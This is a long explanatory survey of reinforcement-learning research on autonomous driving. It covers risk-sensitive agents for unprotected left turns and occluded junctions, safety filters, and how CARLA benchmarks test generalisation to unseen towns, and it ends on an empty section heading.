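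Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested in SUMO whether a deep Q-network could do better than this rule. For each scenario, they set the rule's threshold to the lowest value that caused no collisions. Their simplest agent follows a given path and chooses only whether to wait or go, and it can't stop once it goes. Its input is a top-down grid with each car's heading and speed.

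On a plain left turn, the network and the rule performed similarly. In 10,000 runs, the network succeeded 99.99% of the time and the rule 99.7%. The network took 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 7.0 for the rule. The difference was much larger when the car had to drive straight across six lanes of denser traffic. The rule got across within the 20-second limit in only 39% of runs. The network did so in 98%, but it crashed in 0.84% of runs, while the rule never crashed.

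The reward helps to explain why the network takes such risks. Isele and colleagues gave it 1 point for getting across and −10 for a crash, and took off 0.01 points for each step of 0.2 seconds. Saving five seconds therefore adds 0.25 points, while a crash scores 11 points less than a success. Ignoring discounting, an agent that maximises its average score should accept up to 2.3 percentage points more risk of a crash to save five seconds. No sensible driver would agree to that, but the network learns how bad a crash is only from the reward.

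### Why a bigger crash penalty backfired

Tang and colleagues gave their agent, which controls only its speed, finer control and less predictable traffic. The agent receives 16 numbers as input, possibly four for each of four vehicles. These are exact values for a single moment and don't include earlier positions or drivers' intentions.

Each of the other cars yields to the ego vehicle, ignores it or accelerates when the two get close. The appendix gives the shares in left-turn training as 0% yielding, 80% ignoring and 20% accelerating. Because no driver yielded, the agent had good reason to learn to judge gaps but no reason to learn to recognise when a driver was making room for it.

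A crash scores −50 and an episode that ends without a completed turn scores 0. A successful turn scores

50 × e^(−steps/50) + 10

If a step is a tenth of a second, as in the simulator, this comes to 28 points after 5 seconds, 17 after 10 and 10 after 30. Finishing quickly matters even more here than in the study by Isele and colleagues. An agent that maximises its average score should accept up to a 15% chance of crashing to finish in 5 seconds instead of 10.

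Tang and colleagues tried crash penalties as large as −1000, and the agents became so cautious that they often did not attempt the turn. This may be because a large penalty makes turning worthwhile only when crashes are rare. If success is worth 28 points and a crash −1000, trying is better than staying put only if fewer than about 3% of attempts end in a crash. With a penalty of −50, the limit is 36%. A half-trained agent probably crashes more than 3% of the time, so under the larger penalty it does best by never turning, and it gets no experience from which to improve.

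### Training for the worst outcomes

Tang and colleagues kept the penalty at 50 but had the agent maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of the average return used in ordinary reinforcement learning. CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases, so an α of 0.1 covers the worst 10% and an α of 1 gives the ordinary average.

Formally, let R be the return and q the value that R falls below with probability α. Then

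CVaR = mean of R, given that R ≤ q

Tang and colleagues assume that R follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives a short formula. Write R = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ. The worst share α of outcomes are those in which Z is below z = Φ⁻¹(α). The mean of Z in that range is the integral of x·φ(x) from minus infinity to z, divided by α. Since the derivative of φ(x) is −x·φ(x), the integral is −φ(z), and so

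CVaR = μ − σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

The formula takes the average return and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty that grows as α shrinks.

In an invented example, the agent can go now, with a mean return of 45 and a standard deviation of 30, or wait, with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 5. At α = 0.1 the multiplier φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α is 1.75, so the CVaR is 45 − 52.6 = −7.6 for going and 35 − 8.8 = 26.2 for waiting. A cautious agent therefore waits, even though going has the higher mean. It would go only if α were above about 0.77.

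The paper prints the formula differently. Its equation 9 has the multiplier φ(α)/Φ(α), with α itself where Φ⁻¹(α) should be. The two versions give quite different values:

| α | Textbook multiplier | Multiplier as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.29 |

The printed formula can't be the CVaR at level α, because it does not reduce to the mean at α = 1. It gives the correct multiplier for level Φ(α), which runs only from 0.5 to 0.84 as α goes from 0 to 1. If the software used the printed formula, the setting α = 0.02 made the agent consider the worst 51% of outcomes, not the worst 2%. The formula may just be a misprint. Either way, a smaller α means a more cautious agent, so the comparisons between settings still hold, but α may not be the fraction of outcomes the agent considered.

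Assuming a normal distribution is a bigger simplification, because a left turn usually ends in either success or a crash, with little in between. A return with a 9% chance of −50 and a 91% chance of about 54 has the same mean (45) and standard deviation (30) as the option to go in the example. But its worst 10% of outcomes average about −40, far below the −7.6 from the formula. Tang and colleagues argue that the approximation is tolerable because the crash penalty limits how bad the return can be. The penalty does set that limit, but the approximation can still hide most of the danger, as it does here.

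### Learning how uncertain the future is

To use the formula, the agent needs an estimate of σ as well as μ. Tang and colleagues started from DDPG and had the critic output both a mean and a variance. The variance can be learned step by step, just like the mean. Their equation for it simplifies to

variance now = γ² × (average variance at the next step + variance of the next step's expected return)

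where γ is the discount factor. The first term in the brackets is uncertainty that will remain after the next step, and the second is uncertainty that the next step will resolve. In one example, the critic's estimated standard deviation rises as the car moves into the path of an oncoming vehicle and drops once it has completed the turn.

The agent's policy has to be cautious throughout training. Tang and colleagues explain why it doesn't work to train an ordinary agent and have it pick the action with the best CVaR while driving, though that would be simpler. The critic's estimates assume that the agent will follow its usual policy after that action, so one cautious action helps little if the next one cancels it.

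They also made α an input to both networks and drew a new value for each training episode. An engineer can then set one trained agent to any level of caution without retraining it. In a toy problem with a fast lane that offered higher but more variable rewards, a brute-force search confirmed that the best policy for small α is to stay in the slow lane.

The mathematical justification for the method is weak, because the proof that the training rule improves CVaR assumes that the policy is deterministic and that each action has only one possible result. Under those assumptions the return has no variance, so there is no risk to avoid. The case for the method therefore depends on the driving tests.

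### Faster and denser traffic

Tang and colleagues trained the agent for 5,000 episodes and then tested it in traffic it had not encountered, raising the top speed of the other cars from 20 m/s to as much as 35 m/s (126 km/h) and the probability that a new car appears from 1% to as much as 8%. They compared the agent with DDPG, PPO, C51 and D4PG. The last two learn the whole distribution of returns but still choose actions by its mean. The table gives the percentage of left turns that ended in a collision, out of 100 runs in each case.

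| Traffic | α = 0.02 to 0.3 | α = 0.6 | α = 1.0 | DDPG | PPO | C51 | D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (1%) | 0 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Denser (8%) | 0 | 3 | 26 | 6 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Denser (8%), 10 m/s faster | 0 | 2 | 23 | 19 | 40 | 11 | 2 |
| Denser (5%), 15 m/s faster | 0 | 3 | 21 | 20 | 49 | 14 | 2 |

PPO did worst, with its collision rate rising from 4% to 49%. The cautious settings completed every turn in every test without a collision. DDPG never crashed in the traffic it trained in but crashed in up to 20% of runs in other traffic, so a perfect score in training traffic is weak evidence that an agent will avoid collisions in other traffic.

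Tang and colleagues write that all the other methods got much worse in the harder left-turn tests, but D4PG, one of those methods, kept its collision rate between 1% and 5%. It crashed in 18 of 600 runs across all six tests, while each of the cautious settings had no crashes. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but D4PG achieved most of the improvement over PPO without optimising for bad outcomes.

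The result at α = 1.0 is also odd. If that setting maximised the ordinary average, the agent should have behaved roughly like DDPG, yet it crashed in 15% of runs in familiar traffic. One network had to learn every level of caution, and it may have learned this one badly. Comparing α = 0.1 with α = 1.0 therefore exaggerates the benefit of caution, and DDPG is a fairer reference.

Waiting may also have been easier than it looks, because the tests added at most four cars to each scene. If cars stopped coming before the 30-second limit, an agent could have succeeded just by waiting for an empty road.

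### The cost of caution when merging

The same method did much worse at merging onto a highway. In familiar traffic, every setting up to α = 0.6 succeeded in all runs. In faster or denser traffic, the most cautious setting, α = 0.02, crashed in at most 1% of runs but succeeded in only 1% to 7%. In nearly all the other runs, it neither crashed nor finished. The α = 0.3 setting, which succeeded in every left-turn run, completed 43% to 57% of these merges.

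This failure would not have been visible from the collision rate alone. A car that stops on a merging lane avoids one kind of crash but may be hit from behind. The best compromise was α = 0.6, with collisions in at most 2% of merges and success in 70% to 94%. DDPG succeeded more often, in 95% to 99% of runs, with collisions in 1% to 5%. Nobody could have picked the right setting from the training results, because the merging agent froze only after the traffic changed.

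### From a flat world to CARLA

Tang and colleagues also tested the trained agent in CARLA without further training, giving it the same kind of exact input. In 100 left turns at a junction in Town05, it crashed in 0% of runs at α = 0.2, 24% at α = 0.5 and 42% at α = 1.0. On a merge in Town04, the crash rates were 2%, 4% and 24%, and the agent succeeded in 83% of runs at the most cautious of these settings.

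The CARLA test shows little about unfamiliar road layouts, because the researchers chose these two places for their similar geometry to the original scenes. It is still encouraging that the cautious agent coped at all with a different simulator, where the vehicle physics and the behaviour of the traffic had also changed. CARLA's built-in drivers obey traffic rules, which should have made the turn easier, yet the agent at α = 0.5 crashed far more often than it had at α = 0.6 in the original simulator, where the highest rate was 3%. The study does not identify the cause, and without CARLA results for DDPG or PPO, it can't show whether the risk-sensitive agent transferred better than an ordinary one.

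### Junctions with blocked views

All these agents received the positions of the nearest cars. At a real junction, a parked van or a building often hides part of the road, and the driver has to edge forward to see. Isele and colleagues tested agents in this situation on a left turn across two lanes, with obstructions 30, 60 or 90 metres long. They doubled the traffic density and did not let the other cars brake. The table shows success and collision rates for the hand-written rule and three agents with different sets of actions, none of which includes steering.

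| Controller | 30 m: success / collisions | 60 m: success / collisions | 90 m: success / collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC rule with creeping | 84.1% / 0% | 83.1% / 0% | 87.6% / 0% |
| Wait or go | 70.7% / 29.2% | 57.2% / 36.7% | 26.3% / 27.9% |
| Wait, creep or go | 92.8% / 7.1% | 92.9% / 7.1% | 96.3% / 3.7% |
| Accelerate, hold or slow down | 92.6% / 7.3% | 88.9% / 11.1% | 86.2% / 13.8% |

The agent that could only wait or go had no way to improve its view, and it did badly. Adding the option to creep forward made the largest difference. The agent learned on its own to creep when it could not see, because creeping led to better scores.

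Still, a collision rate of 4% to 7% is terrible, and the rule had no collisions. The agent was faster, averaging 12 seconds with the shortest obstruction, against 29 for the rule. If the reward was the same as in the open-junction tests, saving 17 seconds made up for a 7.7% risk of a crash, which is close to the 7.1% observed. The agent may have learned quite well how the junction works, but acted on a reward that penalized crashes too lightly.

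In *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues changed the reward to penalise danger before a crash happens. Twice a second, their agent in the CARLA simulator chooses to stop, drive at 1 m/s or drive at 5 m/s, while separate software steers. For each crossing lane, the agent's input includes an imaginary car at the edge of the visible area, approaching at the speed limit, to represent traffic that may be hidden.

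In the reward, the agent counts as safe with respect to another vehicle if it can still stop before the area where their paths cross, or can leave that area before the other vehicle arrives. The risk term is 0 if the agent is fully safe, −1 if it can do neither, and in between if the margin is narrow. The most dangerous vehicle determines the total risk.

For example, an agent starting from rest needs 3.3 seconds to travel the 8 metres that get it clear, at the assumed acceleration of 1.5 m/s². For full marks, the other car must arrive at least 3 seconds after that. If that car is doing 10 m/s, it must be at least 63 metres from the crossing area when the agent sets off. At 40 metres, the margin is only 0.7 seconds, and the risk term is about −0.6 unless the agent can still stop in time. By the same test, an agent that cannot see 63 metres up the road should creep forward while it can still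 stop.

(The printed formula for the time margin has its sign reversed, since it subtracts the other car's arrival time from the agent's leaving time. The rest of the reward only makes sense the other way round.)

Kamran and colleagues found that this agent chose safer actions than one whose reward depended only on crashes and successes, and that it hesitated less than one following a rule that allowed for the worst case.

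More recent work has tried other approaches to blocked views. *An End-to-End Collaborative Learning Approach for Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Occluded Scenarios* (2024) uses reinforcement learning with lidar data shared by nearby cars, so that one car can use what another sees. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a planner without reinforcement learning. It crossed a simulated junction with hidden cars in 12.5 seconds, 30% and 24% faster than two more cautious planners. Unlike the planner, data sharing helps only if other cars at the junction have the equipment.

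### Predicting how the other drivers will react

Much of the work on left turns in 2025 and 2026 adds prediction or protection to the learned policy. In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that controls only acceleration in their basic left-turn scenario in SUMO. It receives its own speed and heading, and the distance, direction, speed and heading of six neighbouring vehicles.

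The agent learns a world model, a set of networks that predict the next state of the traffic and the cost of an action, where a collision costs 1. The first network predicts what happens next, and the next one takes that prediction as an extra input and revises it. This chain of predictions is based on level-k reasoning from game theory, in which a player thinks about what others will do, then about what they will do if they have thought about it too. However, the equations contain no separate model of each driver's goals, so it is doubtful how much the networks capture other drivers' reasoning.

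From the predictions, the agent calculates a risk score:

risk = 0.9 × predicted cost + 0.1 × uncertainty

The uncertainty combines randomness in the traffic with differences between the networks' outputs. Training maximises reward while limiting the average risk to 0.5, and the model predicts less far ahead when uncertainty is high. During testing, if the model rates an action as too dangerous, the software adds random noise to it. This is a strange safeguard, because the noise could just as well make the car accelerate.

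Hu and colleagues compared the new agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions that also rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. When new cars appeared with a probability of 0.5 per second, SAC succeeded in 99% of runs and the new agent in 98%. At 0.8 per second, the new agent succeeded in 98% of runs and SAC in 92%, with collision rates of 2% and 8%. Results varied enough between training runs that the two agents' ranges overlap. The researchers also measured each agent during training, at the traffic density it was training in, so the comparison did not test either agent in unfamiliar traffic.

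A clearer benefit is that the new agent crashed less while learning. In the lighter traffic it crashed 73 times, compared with 167 for SAC. Another method with a world model crashed only 51 times, which suggests that the prediction matters more than the game theory. Hu and colleagues found that removing the game-theoretic part increased collisions, but only on a long mixed route where the agent also changed lanes.

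They also simulated a left turn in CARLA with pedestrians and 10 to 15 other vehicles, and compared the agent with ten licensed drivers at a desktop simulator. The agent, which could change lanes in this version, had the highest success rate. This is weak evidence that it is safer than human drivers, because it received exact data about its neighbours while the people had to judge distances from three monitors.

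*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also uses the unprotected left turn, to train an agent against an adversary.

### Caution with a safety filter

Two related studies also use CVaR, but without assuming that returns follow a normal distribution. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, trained agents that steer as well as control speed. Their critics estimate a series of quantiles, the values that the return falls below with given probabilities. Li and colleagues use 32 quantiles and consider the worst quarter of outcomes, so if the quantiles are evenly spaced, the CVaR is the average of the lowest eight. Unlike a normal distribution, the quantiles can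 represent a small chance of a crash alongside a large chance of success.

Both studies add a safety filter that corrects the agent's action when it would bring the car too close to something. The filter uses a control barrier function, here

h = distance² − safe distance²

which is positive as long as the car keeps its distance. The filter changes the agent's action as little as possible while making sure that h does not shrink by more than a set fraction per step. The car can approach another vehicle, but it has to do so more and more slowly as h gets close to zero.

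A fixed filter makes the car very hesitant. When Yu and colleagues added one to a trained agent, the car got stuck in 28% of left turns. Their full system adjusts the filter according to how much about five critics agree, and keeps the agent's own action if enough of them prefer it. It succeeded in 91% of 200 left turns, collided in 6%, and got stuck in 5%.

Li and colleagues tested left turns in denser traffic than the standard setting, with about 30 vehicles per kilometre instead of 20. In this table, a violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules.

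| Agent | Success | Stuck | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.3% | 3.3% | 35.3% |
| CVaR, no filter | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| CVaR, fixed filter | 8.5–9.1% | 83.5–88.1% | 3.4–7.6% |
| CVaR, adjustable filter | 86.3–87.1% | 4.1–5.8% | 7.9–8.8% |

The fixed filter did much more harm here than in the earlier study, probably because it was active during training. An agent that the filter keeps almost stationary never learns to cross. The penalty of −1000 caused the same problem for Tang and colleagues' agent. Li and colleagues also found that considering too small a share of the worst outcomes made the agent freeze, as it did in the merging tests of 2019.

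A violation rate of 8% is still far too high for a real car. The filter also assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, as the old TTC rule does, which is a weakness in this manoeuvre, although Li and colleagues add a network that partly corrects the errors. Their simulated drivers give way according to the rules of priority, so the tests provide little evidence about how the agent would handle drivers who speed up to close a gap.

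In one left turn in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), an agent that controls both steering and speed slows down, swings slightly to the right before turning, waits for the oncoming cars to pass and then accelerates. An agent that controls only throttle and brake can learn to slow down, wait and accelerate in the same way, but it can't swing to the right.

Software without reinforcement learning can also be cautious in most left turns and still crash when a turn starts in a critical situation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) put the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe through 273 unprotected left turns. Of the runs without a collision, 92% were rated ultra-conservative on time to collision, but the system crashed in seven runs and failed the test. All seven started with a time to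 collision of about 1.1 seconds or less.

### Finding out whether a driver will yield

None of these learning agents is rewarded for finding out what another driver intends. People often find out by edging forward and watching whether the oncoming car slows down. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) presents a planner that does this without reinforcement learning. The planner predicts how the other drivers would respond to each of its possible movements, so it can choose one that will reveal whether they are cooperative.

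In 20 simulated left turns through dense traffic, the planner had no collisions and one deadlock. One comparison planner deadlocked because it could not predict what the other driver would do, and another waited when it could have gone. Twenty runs are too few to establish safety, since a planner that crashes in one turn out of ten would still have a 12% chance of completing all 20 without a crash. But the method addresses the 60-metre gap directly, because a small movement forward can show which kind of driver is coming while the car can still stop.

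## Why are agents tested in a town they never trained in?

Researchers trained and tested most of the agents described so far on the same road or junction. An agent can score well there by judging speeds and gaps, which would help on any road, or by learning facts about that one place. Suppose a pedestrian always steps out beside the same bus shelter during training. An agent with a camera could learn to brake for the shelter, and would then get a perfect score on that map but fail to brake for pedestrians elsewhere. Testing it on a map without the shelter would reveal the problem.

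### Evidence of memorising

Learned driving systems do pick up shortcuts like this. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) altered familiar roadworks scenes in CARLA and tested systems that control steering as well as speed. One of them, PlanT 2.0, had learned by copying a rule-based driver and received the exact positions of objects. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the road, its score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes when it met cones rather than to avoid obstacles, and benchmarks that reuse the training scenes can't detect this.

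In most of machine learning, researchers keep the test data separate from the training data. But much work on reinforcement learning tests an agent in exactly the environment where it trained, according to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). This practice makes reinforcement learning especially prone to overfitting. The resulting policies often fail when the environment changes slightly, sometimes even when only the random starting position is new.

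### The generalisation gap

Kirk and colleagues give a formal definition of what such an agent loses. They call whatever varies between episodes, but stays fixed within one, the context, c. In driving, the context includes the town, the weather, the time of day and the destination. Let R(π, c) be the average return of policy π in context c, and let p(c) be the probability of that context. The performance of the policy over a set of contexts C is then the weighted average

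R(π, C) = Σ p(c)·R(π, c) / Σ p(c)

where both sums run over the contexts in C. The generalisation gap is

gap = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no training in the test contexts and no data from them. Driving studies usually replace the return with the success rate, which is easier to interpret.

An agent can have a small gap between its training and test performance and still drive badly. An agent that acts at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. The gap can also be small because the test town is easier than the training town. Suppose agent A succeeds in 90% of drives in training and 70% in a new town, while agent B succeeds in 60% and 58%. B's gap is much smaller, but A is the better driver in both places. Kirk and colleagues see some reason to prefer an agent like B for another new setting, because its performance is more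 predictable, but they recommend looking at test performance first and using the gap as a supplement.

The definition works best when the training and test contexts come from the same source. Procgen, a set of video games for testing agents, generates its levels automatically. Researchers normally train agents on 200 levels and test them on the full range that the generator can produce. Artists made CARLA's towns, and many studies train in one town and test in another. Each average then covers a single town, so the gap describes that pair of towns and not new towns in general.

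There is also no guarantee that an agent can succeed in a new context. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) states that generalizing from a few contexts is impossible unless they share enough structure or the designer adds prior information. Roads share a lot of structure, such as the formula for braking distance, which is the same in every town. Testing in a new town helps show whether the agent has learned this shared structure or the peculiarities of one town.

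### How new is the test?

Even a test in the training town usually contains something new. The table ranks the common kinds of change by how much of the agent's environment they alter, from least to most.

| What is new | What changes |
|---|---|
| Start points and destinations | Which parts of the same roads the agent uses |
| Traffic | The number, speed and behaviour of other road users |
| Weather and light | Camera images, and tyre grip if the simulator models it |
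| Town | Lanes, curves and junctions, and usually buildings and textures as well |
| Simulator | Vehicle physics, sensors and the rules that other drivers follow |
| Real road | All of these together, plus whatever no simulator includes |

How much performance an agent loses depends on what it observes and how varied its training was, not on this order. Rain changes a camera image considerably, but it doesn't affect an agent that receives exact positions unless the road becomes slippery. A change in traffic alone can greatly reduce performance, as it did for the DDPG agent in Tang and colleagues' left-turn tests.

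### The first CARLA experiment

The custom of testing in a separate CARLA town began with the paper that introduced the simulator in 2017. CARLA then had two towns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used Town 1, with 2.9 km of road, for training and Town 2, with 1.4 km, for testing. They compared three ways of building a driver, all of which controlled steering as well as throttle and brake:

- The modular pipeline used neural networks to label the road, lane markings and obstacles in camera images. Hand-written rules then chose a path, and a PID controller followed it.
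- The imitation agent learned to copy about 14 hours of recorded driving, using a forward-facing camera.
- The reinforcement-learning agent used an algorithm called A3C, in which several copies of the agent drive in parallel and train one shared network. Its input was the two latest camera images, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, along with its speed, its distance to the goal, the damage from collisions and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection".

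The third agent received 1 point for each metre it moved closer to the goal and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed it gained. It lost points for collision damage and for moving onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. It lost 2 points for moving fully onto the pavement, but the penalty depended only on changes in how much of the car was there, so the agent lost nothing more by staying and got the 2 points back when it left. Ignoring discounting, it could drive the length of a street on the pavement with no net penalty. The same rule applied to the opposite lane, which may be why this agent averaged one opposite-lane infraction every 180 metres, even in the training town.

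The first three tasks, all without traffic, were a straight drive, a drive with one turn, and navigation between any two points. The fourth added other cars and pedestrians to the navigation task. Start points and destinations were new even in Town 1. The agents were allowed to ignore traffic lights and speed limits. They succeeded if they reached the goal within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h. Collisions did not end the drive, so an agent could hit a pedestrian and still succeed.

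The table shows success rates in percent, in the order training conditions / new town / new weather.

| Task | Modular pipeline | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 98 / 92 / 100 | 95 / 97 / 98 | 89 / 74 / 86 |
| One turn | 82 / 61 / 95 | 89 / 59 / 90 | 34 / 12 / 16 |
| Navigation | 80 / 24 / 94 | 86 / 40 / 84 | 14 / 3 / 2 |
| Navigation with traffic | 77 / 24 / 89 | 83 / 38 / 82 | 7 / 2 / 2 |

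In the new town, the reinforcement-learning agent fell from 89% to 74% on straight drives, from 34% to 12% with one turn, from 14% to 3% on navigation and from 7% to 2% with traffic. In percentage points, the gap is smallest on the hardest task, at 5 points, but only because the agent had so little to lose. Relative to its score in Town 1, it lost 17% of its successes on straight drives and 71% in traffic. (If each figure comes from about 100 drives, as the percentages suggest, chance alone could explain the fall from 7% to 2%, though not the other three.)

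These figures probably understate the loss, because routes in Town 2 were half as long or less. A straight drive averaged 200 metres in Town 1 and 100 metres in Town 2. If failures are spread evenly along the road, an 89% success rate over 200 metres corresponds to 94% over 100 metres, so the fair comparison is between 94% and the 74% achieved in Town 2. For navigation, 14% over 770 metres corresponds to about 40% over 360 metres, the typical route length in Town 2, where the agent's success rate was 3%.

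Because an agent could collide and still succeed, the distance between collisions is a better measure of collision avoidance. In traffic, the reinforcement-learning agent drove 17.8 km per pedestrian hit in Town 1 and 2.55 km in Town 2. For collisions with cars, the distance fell only from 0.58 to 0.41 km, but it was already very short in Town 1. The pedestrian figure for Town 1 is uncertain. In 2018, CARLA's developers tested the two learned agents again, running the whole benchmark three times, and this agent averaged 5.4 km per pedestrian hit in Town 1 and 2.0 km in Town 2. The distance still fell in the new town, but by a factor of about three instead of seven.

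### Was new weather easier than a new town?

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that agents generalise more easily to new weather than to a new town. This is clearly true of the modular pipeline and the imitation agent, which did about as well in new weather as in training, or better, but lost at least half their successes on the two navigation tasks in the new town.

The reinforcement-learning agent did about as well in the new town as in new weather on most tasks. With one turn, it succeeded in 16% of drives in new weather and 12% in the new town, and on the navigation tasks its success rates were almost the same. It did noticeably better in new weather only on straight drives, and that advantage disappeared in the 2018 tests, when it scored 74% in new weather and 79% in the new town.

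In their 2017 paper, Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain this by noting that the systems had trained in four kinds of weather but only one town. Variety in training probably does help, but the reinforcement-learning agent trained in the same four kinds of weather and still did badly in new ones. This may be because the other two systems were prepared differently. The researchers randomly altered the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the imitation agent's training images. They didn't do this for the pipeline's main vision network, but most of that network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The reinforcement-learning agent had neither advantage. It was also so poor at everything except driving straight that a new town or new weather could not make it much worse.

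### What else was different in Town 2

The experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the road layout, because Town 2 also had different textures and 3D models. All three systems relied on cameras, so unfamiliar buildings and road surfaces could have caused errors even if the layout had been the same.

The modular pipeline's results suggest that appearance mattered a great deal. Its rules for choosing a path were hand-written rather than learned in Town 1, yet its success rate on navigation fell from 80% to 24% in the new town. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute its failures to the vision system, which could not reliably find a drivable path there.

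The 2018 tests support the same conclusion. The imitation agent's success rate on navigation in Town 2 rose from 40% to 61%, while its score in Town 1 hardly changed. The developers describe the new results as very close to the old ones and attribute the differences to chance and a minor change in the textures' appearance. But repeated runs of this test varied by only about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 21-point rise. If the textures were responsible, a small change in appearance closed nearly half of the original 46-point gap between the towns without any change to the roads.

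Kirk and colleagues recommend test environments in which researchers can control each factor separately. *Fail2Drive* does this for objects and events. It has 100 pairs of routes. The two routes in each pair share the same location and traffic and differ in only one thing, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. On average, the success rates of seven learned systems were 22.8% lower on the altered routes.

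The four strongest systems coped fairly well when they had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar only in appearance. A score that combines success rate with driving quality fell by 7.2% in those scenes, by 33.6% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% when they needed behaviour they had rarely seen in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or driving slowly behind people walking in the lane. An agent that doesn't steer would face those last two tasks too, because both involve controlling speed. An equivalent test for layouts would keep the buildings, textures and traffic the same and change only the road.

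### Later benchmarks and hidden towns

As CARLA gained more towns, researchers divided them in different ways. NoCrash, from 2019, kept Town 1 for training and Town 2 for testing but added heavier traffic and counted any collision as a failure. Other benchmarks withheld Town 5 from training, and one called LAV withheld Towns 2 and 5. Longest6 instead tested agents on long routes through Towns 1 to 6, where they were also allowed to train. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (2023) reports record results on both LAV and Longest6, although only LAV tests driving in unfamiliar towns.

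Nothing prevents a researcher from training on a public test town. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists training on validation towns as a recurring error in published work. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, avoids this by keeping its test routes secret and running teams' submitted software on CARLA's servers. This confirms the score but doesn't show how a team achieved it. According to the same guide, the published code of the top three entries on the first version of the leaderboard scored much lower than the scores on the website.

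The second version, which CARLA (2023) announced with new regions, routes and traffic situations, has the clearest separation so far between training and test towns. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes 90 training routes in Town 12, 20 validation routes in Town 13 for checking progress during development, and secret test routes in Town 14. These maps are far larger than the original two. The validation routes average 12.4 km each, more than four times the length of all the roads in Town 1. *Traffic Scenarios*, CARLA's list for the competition, includes an unprotected left turn, a sudden stop by the car ahead and a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked car, all of which test speed control.

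CARLA's designers built Towns 12 and 13 as a pair to expose overfitting, which means learning the training data too specifically. But the towns also differ in their buildings, road and pavement textures, and vegetation, according to CARLA's *Town 13* page. As in 2017, a drop in score between them could therefore come from the change in road layout or the change in appearance.

The scoring could also reward stopping early, which matters when reading older results. The score for a route was the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for every infraction. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision with a vehicle multiplied the score by 0.6. An agent that hits one car per kilometre on a 12.4 km route would have 12 collisions if it finished, and score 0.2 out of 100. If it stopped after 2 km, it would have completed 16% of the route with two collisions,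 and score 5.8. Some teams noticed this and had their cars stop early. In March 2025, CARLA introduced version 2.1, which replaced the multiplied penalties with a linear rule, and advised against comparing scores between the two versions.

### Tests on familiar towns

Bench2Drive, now one of the most widely used CARLA benchmarks, tests systems in towns they have already seen. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one difficult situation, spread across all of CARLA's towns. Zimmerlin and colleagues therefore call it a "training" benchmark. They compare it to level 4 autonomy, in which a car drives itself within a limited area, and the Town 13 test to level 5, in which it can drive anywhere.

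A high score on a familiar map can't show whether an agent has learned to avoid collisions or has only learned the map. There is a reasonable case for testing on familiar maps if a driverless taxi operates in only one city, since it doesn't need to cope with another and its developer could train it in a simulated copy of that city, but the streets of a real city change.

Training in the test town can raise a planner's score substantially. In *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), a planner trained partly in Town 13 scored 28.6 out of 100 on that town's routes, while one trained without Town 13 scored 13.4. Some of that difference may be due to less varied training data, since leaving out Town 13 removed almost 40% of the original data.

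### Practice in 2026

Both kinds of test are in use in 2026. The leaderboard is still at version 2.1, with the same routes as in 2023. CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* provides routes for training, validation and local testing, but the routes for the official evaluation remain secret. Many developers of complete driving systems also report results on Bench2Drive, which is quicker to run. *Fail2Drive* adds unfamiliar situations but not necessarily an unfamiliar town, because all its routes are in Town 13 and agents may train on that map, except on the new routes, scenarios and objects.

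Agents that control only speed have no standard test of this kind. The leaderboard bans privileged input, which excludes most of them described so far because they use exact positions from the simulator. Designers of speed-only agents choose their own training and test roads, traffic and measures of success, so collision rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

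## What does a new road layout change for an agent that does not steer?

A separate rule handles the steering and braking works the same way everywhere, but a new road layout can still change how long the car will be in somebody's way. The harder decisions about speed depend on that time. When braking for a pedestrian standing on a straight road, the agent should do about equally well on any map, provided it receives exact positions and the tyres grip equally well.

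### The same gap at a wider junction

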